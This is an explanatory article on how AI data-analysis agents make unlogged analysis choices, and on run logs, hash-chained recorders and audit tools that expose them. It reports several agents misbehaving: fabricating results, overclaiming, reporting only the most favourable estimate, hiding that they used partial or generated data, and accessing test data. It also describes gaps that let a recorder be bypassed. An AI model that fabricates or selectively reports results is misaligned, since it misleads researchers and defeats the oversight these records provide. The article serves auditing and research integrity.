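# Analysis choices an AI agent makes in its reasoning, without a logged run

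## What a run log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent for data analysis is a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text) with tools for opening files, running code and reading the output. A researcher gives it a dataset and a question, and it returns a written report, usually with an estimate and a test result. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents.

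The agent works in a loop. The model reasons about the task in text, then writes a command. The software around the model runs the command and adds the output to the model's context, the text it works from. The model reads the output, reasons again and writes the next command, until it writes the report. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran almost 5,000 analyses this way. Each agent had a Python session that kept its variables between commands, a command-line shell and a file editor, and had to stop after 250 messages or an hour. It then submitted its code, a narrative report, a p-value and a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis.

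The model reads only the part of a dataset that gets into its context. A ten-line summary of a 100,000-row file may be enough for it to choose an analysis, even if it never reads the file itself.

### A log with one test in it

Suppose a school district tries out a reading programme on 400 pupils, and the programme has no effect. The pupils fall into ten subgroups of 40, girls and boys in each of five school years. Within each subgroup, a lottery puts 20 pupils on the programme and leaves the other 20 with their usual lessons. An agent later receives the test scores and a request to find out what the programme did. Here is its run log, the record of the code it ran and the outputs it got back, with the code put into plain words.

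| Entry | What the agent executed | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the file | 400 rows; columns for school year, sex, programme (yes or no), reading score |
| 2 | Print the average score of programme pupils minus that of the others, for each subgroup | Year 2: girls +1.2, boys −2.6. Year 3: girls +0.4, boys +3.3. Year 4: girls −4.1, boys −0.9. Year 5: girls +2.0, boys +7.1. Year 6: girls −1.8, boys −3.5 |
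| 3 | Test the difference among Year 5 boys, 20 pupils against 20 | Difference 7.1 points, t = 2.25, p = 0.03 |
| 4 | Save the report | File written |

The report's only finding is that the programme raised the reading scores of Year 5 boys by 7.1 points (p = 0.03). Between entries 2 and 3 of the run log, the agent wrote a short paragraph to itself. It noted that the average difference was close to zero but the gap among Year 5 boys stood out. It then reasoned that boys of that age often lag in reading, so a programme might plausibly help them most. The run log does not contain this paragraph because it is text, not code.

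The test in entry 3 compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the individual scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each group has 20 pupils, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points (10 × √(2/20)). The observed difference of 7.1 points is 2.25 times that. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if the programme has no effect, is then about 0.03.

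A procedure's false-positive rate is how often it reports an effect when there is none, so a single result doesn't have one. Many fields count p ≤ 0.05 as an effect, which gives a false-positive rate of 5% if the test was fixed beforehand. Gunsilius and colleagues write the general condition as Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α, meaning that over repeated datasets without an effect, a valid test gives a p-value at or below any threshold α in at most a share α of cases. This condition assumes a fixed test. If an agent picks the test after looking at the data, the relevant quantity becomes Pr(p ≤ α | the agent chose this test), which may exceed α. This can happen whenever what the agent saw affected its choice, even if it wasn't searching for a good result.

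The figure of 0.03 in entry 3 is calculated only from 40 scores, so it would be the same if the district had named Year 5 boys a year before the first lesson.

### Run log, access log, reasoning trace

A run log lets readers check that a number in a report came from the data. Anyone with the reading agent's log, for example, can rerun entry 3 and get 0.03. This check is important with language models. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found agents that submitted confident reports with entirely invented results, so they used a second model to compare each report with the full transcript of commands and outputs.

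How much a log holds depends on who set it up. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, describes researchers who prompt a chat assistant for one causal estimate after another. The assistant does not flag the earlier specifications, and the exchange leaves no auditable record unless the researcher builds one. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) sets out a stricter protocol with written instructions, a fixed evaluator, a single script that the agent may edit and a complete log of experiments. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, went further and made each agent fit 100 models, ten at a time, and log the code, result and rationale for every one before it picked a model to report.

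An access log records everything about the data that entered the agent's context, including previews, summaries and plots. For the reading agent, it would add little to the run log, because the agent got its table by running code and the table is already in entry 2. An access log would add more if the agent learned about the data without running code, for example if the district pasted a few rows into its request, attached a chart, or supplied a codebook that lists average scores by year. Any look at the data counts as a peek if it comes before the agent has settled on an analysis and could inform that choice, whether or not the agent ran code to get it.

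The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. It is the one place where the paragraph about Year 5 boys might turn up. Miao and colleagues print passages from two agents, one prompted with anti-immigration beliefs and the other with pro-immigration beliefs. Both had fitted simple regressions of support for the welfare state on immigration and got small negative estimates. The first agent noted the negative effect as a finding. The second wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and moved on to a different model. A run log would record both agents' regressions, but not why the second agent set its own aside.

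*Decision-Centric Research* (2026) observes that when a model makes a choice within its generated reasoning, someone has to work out what the alternatives were and what criterion the model used before anyone can judge the choice. *Atlas* (2026) similarly criticizes execution logs for listing events in chronological order and leaving the reader to reconstruct which directions the agent pursued, which it set aside, and why.

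The written report usually contains less than the code. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examines 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and matches each decision in the code to the prose. Between 7 and 9% of the decisions were "silent", meaning they were carried out in the code but not mentioned in the report. A run log solves that problem because it lets readers see the code. It doesn't help with the choice of Year 5 boys, because the code in entry 3 only carries out a choice the agent had already made.

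### Choices that leave no run behind

An analysis path is the full set of choices that turns a dataset into a reported claim: the outcome, sample, exclusions, model, metric and decision rule. The research question seldom determines all of these. Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices left open to the analyst, whether human or agent. Gunsilius and colleagues give examples from a classic study of fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. An analyst can measure employment in full-time equivalents or by headcount, drop or recode the restaurants that left the survey, and adjust for many different sets of variables.

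An agent can exploit this freedom by running several analyses and reporting only the one it prefers. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an opportunistic researcher who does this, trying one reasonable analysis after another until something comes out significant. A complete run log exposes this kind of p-hacking because a reader can count the attempts. One agent that Gunsilius and colleagues studied had a prompt, in the voice of a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, that told it to lead with the most compelling finding on immigration and welfare. The log shows that it ran the same regression on six welfare questions and reported the one about support for the unemployed, because that one had "the clearest negative estimate".

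The reading agent could see ten subgroups and tested one. An unlogged choice is one an agent makes between analyses without running those it rejects, so the run log doesn't record them. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, writing about human analysts, argued that such choices can invalidate a p-value even if the analyst runs only one test. They used the term "garden of forking paths" for the analyses the analyst would have chosen if the data had looked different.

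Unlogged choices come in at least five kinds, and it pays to keep them apart because they leave traces in different places.

The plainest example of an unlogged choice is one an agent makes after seeing a preview, a summary or a plot, such as when it prints ten differences and tests the largest. Gunsilius and colleagues use an example with only two options, in which an agent studying a rise in the minimum wage can look at teenagers or adults. If it chooses teenagers because their employment seems to have responded more, the p-value will generally be invalid, even though the agent runs one correct test and reports it accurately.

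An agent can also reject an analysis in its reasoning because it can guess the result. The ten subgroups are the same size, so the difference for all 400 pupils is the average of the ten printed numbers, 0.1 points. The agent can see that a test on all the pupils would find nothing, so it never runs that test, although most people would consider it the obvious one to run.

The agent also chooses a metric or outcome. If the file had held both a comprehension score and a reading speed, the agent might have reported comprehension after a summary showed that speed had not changed. Such choices are easy to overlook because they resemble definitions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which covers studies of agents rather than studies by them, lists the metric, the prompt, the model and the number of retries among the settings that combine to produce a very large number of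 possible experiments.

The agent can make a fourth kind of choice without looking at the data, using knowledge of the dataset that it gained in training. If an agent has read that an earlier trial of the same programme found gains among older boys, it might go straight to analysing that group. In a similar case, some of Bertran and colleagues' pilot agents recalled the published findings on football referees instead of analysing the file. The risk differs across the three datasets in the main runs. The referee data and the conclusions from them are widely known, while the findings from the other two are less likely to be in the training data. For one of those two, the researchers also reversed the direction of the original study's hypothesis. Even a perfect access log would not show this knowledge, because it was in the model before the session began.

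The last kind of choice is which rule to use to turn an estimate into a verdict. With p = 0.03 in one subgroup, the agent can write that the programme works for Year 5 boys, or it can decide that a claim about a subgroup requires p below 0.01 or an effect in the whole sample first. It runs no code in either case. Balaji and colleagues found that the rule for declaring an effect statistically supported was one of the points on which analyses of the referee data differed. The instructions in Bertran and colleagues' experiments allowed for this choice, since each agent had to give its verdict on the "totality" of its analysis.

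An agent can make several unlogged choices in one run. In a run with four log entries, the reading agent chose its analysis after seeing a summary, dropped the test on all pupils because it could guess the answer, and settled on a rule for its verdict.

### One log, several agents

Suppose a second agent has instructions, written before the trial, that name Year 5 boys as the only group to test. These instructions are a preregistration, a dated statement of the analysis that somebody fixes before seeing the data. The agent loads the file, prints the subgroup table to check that nothing is missing, runs the test and saves the report. Its run log has the same entries as the first agent's. The entries would also be the same for an agent that always tests the subgroup with the biggest gain, and for one that would have reported the average for all pupils if it had been large enough.

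These agents differ in their selection rule, the function φ(y) that gives the analysis the agent would have chosen for each possible dataset y. They also differ in their menu, the set of analyses from which the reported one could have come. The second agent's menu has one analysis, while the others have ten or more. The log covers only what happened on the observed dataset.

Readers are unlikely to work out for themselves what a log leaves out. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) showed 48 people the work of a data-analysis agent and asked what they would try next. The participants rarely proposed a specific alternative to the agent's choices, and those who saw only one analysis, picked for its extreme result, relied on it more than those who saw several. Someone looking at the reading agent's log is in the same position as the participants who saw one analysis.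 The entries are all true, the test is correct and the p-value follows from the 40 scores, but it is unclear whether even a careful reading of the log can establish how free the agent was to pick another group.

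## The case for complete records of what the agent did

The reading agent's log has four entries, but much more passed through the software around the agent. That software could have saved the district's request, every output it delivered to the model, and everything the model wrote before acting. On the most optimistic view of AI data analysis, a record this complete would make the choices behind a result auditable for the first time.

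Human analysts leave a far less complete record. Miao and colleagues observe that they rarely record every specification they consider, fit and discard, and that most papers contain only the analysis the researchers selected. Even the code for that analysis often fails. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks, files that mix code with its output, whose required software would still install. Of these, 1,203 ran without an error and 879 gave the original result.

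A human analyst might see a chart on a colleague's screen or remember a figure from last year's trial, and no software would record it. But all the information an agent receives during a run comes in messages that the software can save. A complete set of these messages would therefore serve as both a run log and an access log, although it would omit what the model learned in training.

Miao and colleagues conclude that AI makes the garden of forking paths "easier to search, but also easier to audit". Their agents' conclusions leaned towards the beliefs in their prompts, but the agents also logged more than 6,000 specifications for one question about immigration and welfare, at a cost of about $100. No comparable record exists for the human teams who studied the same question.

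Developers don't often publish complete records of what their agents did yet. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's hands

A log is poor evidence about an agent if the agent writes it. In an earlier benchmark of nine models, Brueckner and colleagues found overclaiming in 31.4% of assessments, more than any other failure. They therefore designed K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant that runs on the scientist's own computer, to monitor the agent and write the log itself. The agent can create files and run commands, but it has no tool for writing to the log.

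Each action adds one line to a plain-text file. The line records the tool and its inputs, the time, the model, and the files that the action read or changed, each with a fingerprint of its contents. The application can't always determine which action changed a file, so it labels every link between an action and a file. A link is "observed" if the application detected it directly, "inferred" if a neighbouring action might have made the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's own statement.

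Brueckner and colleagues list several gaps in the log. It doesn't record random seeds, the versions of software libraries, or computations on remote machines. It also doesn't record what happens within a command, because the application only compares the project folder before and after. If a script tested all ten subgroups of pupils and saved one result, the log would show that the script ran and that one new file appeared. A reader would have to open the script to learn about the other nine tests.

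A researcher can easily alter a plain-text log on their own computer. Hash chains make such changes detectable.

### How a hash chain works

A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a text or file. A common formula, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes for an input of any length. Changing one character of the input changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash. The file fingerprints in K-Dense BYOK are hashes of this kind.

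To chain a log, the recorder hashes each entry together with the hash before it. Here is how that would work for the reading agent, where H is the formula and ‖ joins two pieces of text:

1. The agent loads the file, and the recorder computes h₁ = H(entry 1).
2. The agent prints the ten subgroup differences, and the recorder computes h₂ = H(entry 2 ‖ h₁).
3. The agent tests Year 5 boys, and the recorder computes h₃ = H(entry 3 ‖ h₂).
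4. The agent saves its report, and the recorder computes h₄ = H(entry 4 ‖ h₃).
5. The recorder sends h₄ to someone outside the district, such as the journal that will review the report.

Suppose an official deletes entry 2 so that the test of Year 5 boys looks planned. The stored h₃ no longer fits, because it depends on h₂. The official can recompute the later hashes in a fraction of a second to make the shortened log consistent, but its last hash will differ from the one the journal holds. Without the journal's copy, the chain would offer very little protection against the person who keeps the log. The journal needs to store only 32 bytes, and it doesn't have to see the pupils' data unless a dispute arises.

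An agent that works for days may produce thousands of entries, and an auditor may want to check just one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that groups entries into batches. It hashes the entries of a batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, M, represents the whole batch. To confirm that an entry belongs to a batch of 100, an auditor needs only about seven other hashes. The recorder then links each batch t to the previous one by computing Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), so a missing batch breaks the chain. It publishes each R on a public blockchain, which serves as the journal.

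In tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. Recording added about 48 microseconds per entry, and publication cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties can agree on one in advance. A researcher and a journal could usually reach that agreement.

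### What a matching hash proves

If the last hash matches the one the outsider received, nobody has changed, deleted or reordered an entry since then. This matters for the reading agent because entry 2 is the most revealing part of its log. The hash chain prevents the district from hiding that the agent saw ten differences before it tested one.

A matching hash does not prove that everything relevant went through the recorder. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues protects the events that reach the recorder, but they state that capturing every event is not a goal. If an attacker takes over the computer, the system can't guarantee that later entries are trustworthy.

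An analyst could exploit this gap without attacking anything, and every hash would still match. They could open the test scores in a spreadsheet, notice the Year 5 boys' scores and then ask the agent to test that group. They could also run the agent ten times without the recorder, pick the result they like and run it once more with the recorder on.

In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) measures how much a recorder can miss even when nobody is trying to avoid it. NovaFabric saves both model calls and tool calls, so its record includes what the agent read. It then seals the whole run with a digital signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. In ten test scenarios, it captured every expected model call and every expected call to tools that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. Each scenario also had a list of the other kinds of evidence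 a full record should contain. Against those lists, the records were about 65% complete, because NovaFabric does not yet capture some categories of event.

Whoever holds the signing key can also seal a false record, and no later check will detect it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's technical report, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), describes a recorder whose errors, by default, never interrupt the agent. This makes sense for a company that needs its software to keep running. In a scientific audit, it would be safer to stop the agent when the recorder fails, since otherwise an analysis may finish with part of its record missing.

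### How much records help auditors

Records are only useful if someone can find problems in them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two AI scientist systems, which take a research task from the first idea to a finished paper, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. In one experiment, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a dataset without telling the systems, so no sound method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. Luo and colleagues found that in these runs it had used only part of the data or generated new data, and that the finished papers sometimes left this out.

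Records can also clear an agent of suspicion. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and added noise that made one of them look worse. One system, Agent Laboratory, reported only the first measure on the list in all 20 runs of one version of the prompt. A reader who saw a single paper might suspect that it had picked the better number. But it made the same choice in the ten runs where the noise made that measure look worse, and the traces showed that it had chosen while planning the work, so it was not responding to the results. The choice was still arbitrary, since the system reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs when the researchers reversed the order of the list.

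Luo and colleagues then measured how much records help an auditor. For each of four problems, they assembled 200 research projects, half with the problem and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. A language model looked for the problem in either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Problems caught | False alarms |
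|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Leaking test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |

Giving the auditor the logs and code more than doubled the share of selective reporting cases it caught (last row), and false alarms hardly changed. It still missed a third of the cases. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, so a current one might do better with the same files.

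These problems all leave a trace, however. In the cases of selective reporting, a system ran several experiments and reported the best one, so the auditor could compare the paper with the full set of runs. When a problem was too rare, the researchers inserted it by hand, and for data leaks they edited the logs to match. They acknowledge that their methods may not work for misuse that never shows up in the logs. An auditor of the reading agent would have no discarded tests to count, but it might notice that the agent printed ten differences just before it tested the largest, which would be a good reason to ask questions.

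*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system designed around the needs of an auditor. The system saves a checkpoint for every action and organises the work into queries, each with its own report and, where relevant, a snapshot of the code. A separate audit agent can read all of this. Scientists can ask the audit agent why the system ran an analysis, have it reproduce a result, or return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. Human analysts can't restart from an earlier point in the same way, because they can't forget the results they have seen.

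To test the auditor, Queen and colleagues inserted errors into the system's records. The auditor found them with an F1 score of 96.5%, which is high only if an auditor misses few errors and raises few false alarms. In a study with human reviewers, those who could use the audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of those who had only the paper and the code. Compared with manual review, scientists who worked with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors. The reviewers with audit agents had help with searching as well as a fuller record, so these figures don't show how much the record alone contributed.

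The audit agents also found that the research system had accessed test data while developing a model. Queen and colleagues located the round in which this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions on the system and repeated the work. If a human team had done the same, probably nobody would have known.

### Recording what the agent rejected

A more ambitious proposal is to also record the options an agent rejected and its reasons. Researchers disagree about whether logs should include reasoning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which is about benchmark tests, treats the reasoning chain as an especially important part of the log because it often shows an agent's intent before the agent acts. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that reasoning text varies between models and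 versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that model providers may forbid customers to log it. A recorder built on their principle would omit the reading agent's paragraph about Year 5 boys. Keeping that paragraph would help only to the extent that the agent's written reasoning is complete.

In K-Dense BYOK, the agent records its reasoning in a separate notebook as it works. Entries can be hypotheses, methods, observations, decisions or notes, and an observation can link to the hypothesis it supports or refutes. If the agent corrects an entry, the old version stays visible with a line through it. The notebook is only the agent's account, but readers can compare it with the application's log. For the reading agent, the notebook might contain the hypothesis that the programme helps older boys most. Readers would see in the log that the agent had already printed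 the subgroup table when it wrote this, so they would know not to treat the hypothesis as a prediction.

*Atlas* presents an agent's run as a tree whose branches are the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, each with the agent's rationale. The designers first interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents, some of whose runs had lasted more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. The designers then asked 14 researchers to review two long runs, one in Atlas and one in a standard workspace. The participants reported that decisions were clearer in Atlas and that reviewing took less effort. Both workspaces included the complete transcript, so the benefit must have come from how Atlas presents a run. These results are the participants' own ratings, and they don't establish that reviewers would spot a hidden choice more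 often with Atlas.

For the reading agent, such a tree would have one branch for the test of Year 5 boys. It could have another for the test on all 400 pupils, which the agent set aside after noting that the average difference was close to zero. Year 4 girls scored 4.1 points lower on the programme, but the tree would probably leave them out because the agent wrote nothing about them.

Reasons are hard to add to a record afterwards. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct how scientists had used a microscope from 118,298 records it saved between 2023 and 2026. They could recover working sessions, probable changes of probe and patterns in how people adjusted the settings, but not failed operations, unsaved adjustments or the reasons for decisions. The files didn't even show whether a person or a program was in control. Kalinin and colleagues therefore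 propose that future instruments keep a "Decision Trace" as work proceeds, alongside records of the sample and the instrument. It would describe the human, algorithmic or agentic logic behind each action.

Applied to data analysis, this idea would require the agent to fill in a decision record before it runs a test. The reading agent's record might look like this, between entries 2 and 3 of its log:

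| Field | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Data seen so far | Average difference in each of the ten subgroups |
| Candidate actions | Test all 400 pupils; test all ten subgroups; test Year 5 boys only |
| Choice | Test Year 5 boys only |
| Reason | Largest gap in the table; boys of this age often lag in reading |
| Reason for rejecting the others | Average difference is close to zero; most subgroup gaps are small |
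| Rule for the verdict | Report an effect if p ≤ 0.05 |
| Who decided | The agent, without instructions from the district |

This record would be much better than the four-entry log. Readers would learn that the agent considered other analyses and chose this one because of what it had seen, so they could treat p = 0.03 as the best of several possible results. The record would also fix the rule for the verdict before the agent knew the p-value, so the agent could not choose the rule to suit the result, which it could otherwise do without a logged run.

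A form like this can only cover decisions that its designers thought of. Balaji and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertran and colleagues as a warning. The researchers recovered 1,120 items from the agents' analyses, and about a third fell outside a fixed list of categories. In one example, a decision that the list didn't cover changed the conclusion. A decision record would need room for choices that nobody anticipated, and the agent would have to recognise them as choices.

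Complete records would distinguish some of the agents that have the same run log as the reading agent. For example, a recorder that saves every message to the model would save the preregistered agent's instructions. It would be less able to tell the agent that always tests the subgroup with the largest gain from the one that would have reported the average for all pupils if that average had been large enough. Their choices would differ only if the scores had been different, so with these 400 scores both could list the same candidates, give the same reason and run the same test.

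## The case that no count of runs can bound the choices

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that an unlogged choice can invalidate a p-value. If this is right, counting the runs in a log cannot establish how much freedom an agent had in choosing its analysis.

Their paper discusses studies in psychology and partly corrects Gelman's earlier description of some published studies as "fishing expeditions", a phrase that suggested the researchers had tried one comparison after another until something came out significant. Gelman and Loken say they have no reason to think that researchers regularly do this. They think it is more common for a researcher to perform one reasonable analysis, but one who could have chosen another, equally reasonable analysis if the data had turned out differently.

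### Four procedures

Gelman and Loken write y for the data and T for the test statistic, the number a test calculates from the data (2.25 in the reading agent's test). They write φ for the choices behind the test, such as which cases to exclude, which variables to control for and which comparison to make. They distinguish four procedures, all of which the reading trial can illustrate.

| Procedure | Notation | In the reading trial | Tests in the log |
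|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed test | T(y) | The trial covers only Year 5 boys, and only one test is possible | 1 |
| A preregistered choice | T(y; φ) | The district names Year 5 boys before the trial | 1 |
| One test chosen in light of the data | T(y; φ(y)) | The agent prints ten differences and tests the largest | 1 |
| Fishing | T(y; φ_best(y)) | The agent tests all ten subgroups and reports the best result | 10 |

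Preregistration fixes the analysis choices, φ, before the data, y, are seen, whereas in T(y; φ(y)) a selection rule sets them according to the data, so a different set of scores may lead to a different test. A count of runs would detect only fishing, because fishing involves running many tests and reporting the best result.

Gelman and Loken claim that researchers often follow T(y; φ(y)) while believing that they follow T(y; φ). When someone points this out, the researchers think they are being accused of fishing. They answer, truthfully, that they ran one test, and believe this settles the matter.

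A count of runs doesn't bound the agent's choices, because a p-value is a probability over all the datasets that chance might have produced, not only the one at hand. Calculating it requires knowing what the agent would have done with each dataset. If some would have led the agent to test Year 4 girls and others to test Year 2 boys, the false positives from those tests count as well.

The analyst may have no sense of making a choice. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions concern health care or when they concern the military. A pattern that appeared only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would one that appeared only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. Either analysis would seem to follow directly from the hypothesis.

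Michael Wiebe, an economics student, later suggested to Gelman that an analyst who picks among such comparisons is really running many tests. Gelman replied, in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, that this is multiple *potential* testing. The researcher notices a striking pattern among men, tests only that comparison, and can honestly say they ran no other test.

### Bem's reply

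One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2011 paper in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed to have found evidence of extrasensory perception. In the first experiment, 100 students tried to guess on which side of a screen an image would later appear. They were right 53.1% of the time for erotic images, against the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.01), but did no better than chance for other images.

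Gelman had pointed out that many other results could have counted as a success. The students might have done well on all the images, or only on the nonerotic ones, if the erotic ones distracted them. They might have improved during the session, which would suggest learning, or got worse, which would suggest fatigue.

In reply to criticism of this kind, Bem and two colleagues said that the hypothesis about erotic images was specific, came from earlier experiments and did not depend on the other images. They also said they had done no data exploration that required an adjustment for multiple analyses.

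Gelman and Loken accept this account of the researchers' motives but reply that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. In the theory, people feel arousal before they see an erotic image. If the students had done significantly *worse* than chance on these images, that would also have fitted, because arousal could have interfered with their precognition. If men had done better with erotic images and women with romantic ones, that would have seemed a natural implication of the theory too. An analysis can therefore depend on the data even if no one explored them.

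The reading agent's paragraph about Year 5 boys has the same weakness. If the largest gap had been among Year 2 girls, the agent could have written just as sensibly that a programme helps most when children are starting to read.

Nobody can check what Bem's team would have done with other data, which limits the argument. Gelman and Loken offer indirect evidence by comparing two 2013 studies from the same journal, both on how the menstrual cycle affects behaviour. One compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Either team could have used the other's rule and said it was following the literature. This shows that the choice was open, but not that either team would have switched.

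Researchers might also concede the point and say that a paper should report what they found, not just what they expected. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic, since their own most important hypotheses came from looking at data. But they say the argument from the p-value then no longer holds, because researchers can't claim that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

### The false-positive rate of a single test

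The size of the problem is easy to calculate for the reading trial. Suppose the programme does nothing, and an agent prints the differences for k subgroups and then tests only the largest in absolute value. A test of any one subgroup chosen beforehand would give p > 0.05 with probability 0.95. The subgroups have no pupils in common, so the probability that all k tests would give p > 0.05 is 0.95^k.

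The subgroups also have the same size and about the same spread, so the largest difference has the smallest p-value. The agent therefore reports an effect whenever at least one of the k tests would have been significant, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^k.

| Subgroups the agent chooses among (k) | False-positive rate | Tests in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 1 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1 |
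| 10 | 40.1% | 1 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 1 |

With ten subgroups, the agent would report an effect in about 40% of trials of a useless programme. An agent that tested all ten in search of an effect would have the same rate, but its log would show ten tests. Printing the averages gave the first agent nearly everything it would have learned from the other nine tests. It would get a p-value of 0.03 or lower, as it did here, in 26% of such trials (1 − 0.97^10).

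These figures assume that the possible analyses are independent. The false-positive rate is lower if they overlap, as they usually do when an agent chooses between outcomes or exclusion rules for the same people. In one simulation, researchers could test either of two related outcomes or their average. The false-positive rate was 9.5%, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. The rate also falls slightly if the software estimates the spread separately for each subgroup, because the largest difference won't always have the smallest p-value.

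The probability that the finding about Year 5 boys is false also depends on how often such programmes work, so 40.1% is not that probability either. *Hypothetico‐Deductive Reasoning in Direct Oral Anticoagulant Trial Meta‐Analyses* applies the same formula to published reviews of drug trials, where the median review contained ten tests. It gets 40% and gives the same warning about that figure.

More data would not lower the rate, but it would shrink the gaps that chance produces. With 40,000 pupils instead of 400, the standard error in each subgroup would be about 0.3 points instead of 3.2, and the largest such gap would usually be well under a point. Gelman and Loken likewise say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurements.

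### Identical logs, different error rates

The table has a more general consequence. Gelman and Loken do not state it, and the derivation that follows is this reference's own.

Let L(φ, y) be the run log that an agent with selection rule φ produces when it analyses dataset y. Let R(φ) be that agent's false-positive rate over all the datasets that could arise if the programme had no effect.

1. Agent A always tests Year 5 boys. Agent B always tests the subgroup with the largest difference. Both print the ten differences first.
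2. In the observed scores, y*, the largest difference is among Year 5 boys. Both agents therefore run the same commands on the same file and get the same outputs, so L(φ_A, y*) = L(φ_B, y*).
3. Their error rates differ: R(φ_A) is 5% and R(φ_B) is 40.1%.
4. Suppose that some function g could turn any log into the correct rate. Given this log, g would have to return 5%, because A left it, and 40.1%, because B left it. A function returns one value for one input, so g does not exist.

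The number of tests is computed from the log alone, so by this argument it can't measure the error rate. Neither can a weighted count of tests, or a suspicion score that a language model assigns after reading the log.

Many other agents would have left the same log. One that considers only boys would choose among five subgroups and have a rate of 22.6%. One that considers only boys in Years 5 and 6 would have a rate of 9.8%. An agent that tests all 400 pupils whenever their average difference looks large enough, and otherwise tests the largest subgroup, would have a rate of just over 41%.

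An upper bound based only on the run log must hold for every agent that could have left that log. Here it would have to be above 41%, even if the log came from agent A. It would have to be higher still if an agent might have chosen its outcome or exclusions based on the data. A tighter bound requires a limit on the choices available to the agent, which can't be determined from the run log.

A count of runs can also overstate the risk of a false positive. Suppose the district preregisters Year 5 boys as its main test and asks the agent to run the other nine for information. The log then contains ten tests, but the false-positive rate of the main claim is still 5%.

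The argument applies to any record of one dataset unless the record includes the rule itself, for example as written instructions from the district. If agent A always tests Year 5 boys because of something the model learned in training, someone would have to run both agents on other scores to tell them apart. This is possible with software but was not possible with Bem's team.

### Whether unmade tests count

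Many people find it hard to accept that an unperformed analysis can affect a completed one. A commenter on Gelman's blog post *In one of life's horrible ironies* objected that a comparison can't confound the results until someone makes it, and doubted that researchers can tell which choices will lead to significance just by looking at a dataset.

Another commenter described a trial with three doses of a drug. The researchers break the results down by dose and sex, notice that women on the high dose did much better than men on the low dose, and test only that difference. Six groups make 15 pairs, so they have informally made 15 comparisons. The doubt that anyone can see significance on sight is weak once an agent has printed ten averages side by side, though it may be fair for a raw file of 400 rows.

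The psychologist Mark Rubin has developed the objection furthest, although he began by granting much of the case. His paper *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem* (2017) considers a researcher who decides from the sample whether to remove questionnaire items, transform the scores and add control variables. These three yes-or-no decisions make eight possible tests, and Rubin agrees that they raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 33.66%, even if the researcher follows only one path. He adds that preregistering a rule such as "transform the scores if they are skewed" does not help, because the rule still leads to different tests in different samples.

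In that paper, Rubin accepts two solutions. Researchers can use a stricter significance threshold if they know how many paths there are. They can also abandon the Neyman–Pearson approach, which judges a test by its errors over a long run of repeated studies. Ronald Fisher instead interpreted p-values in relation to the current sample, and under his interpretation only the tests that researchers actually perform on that sample matter.

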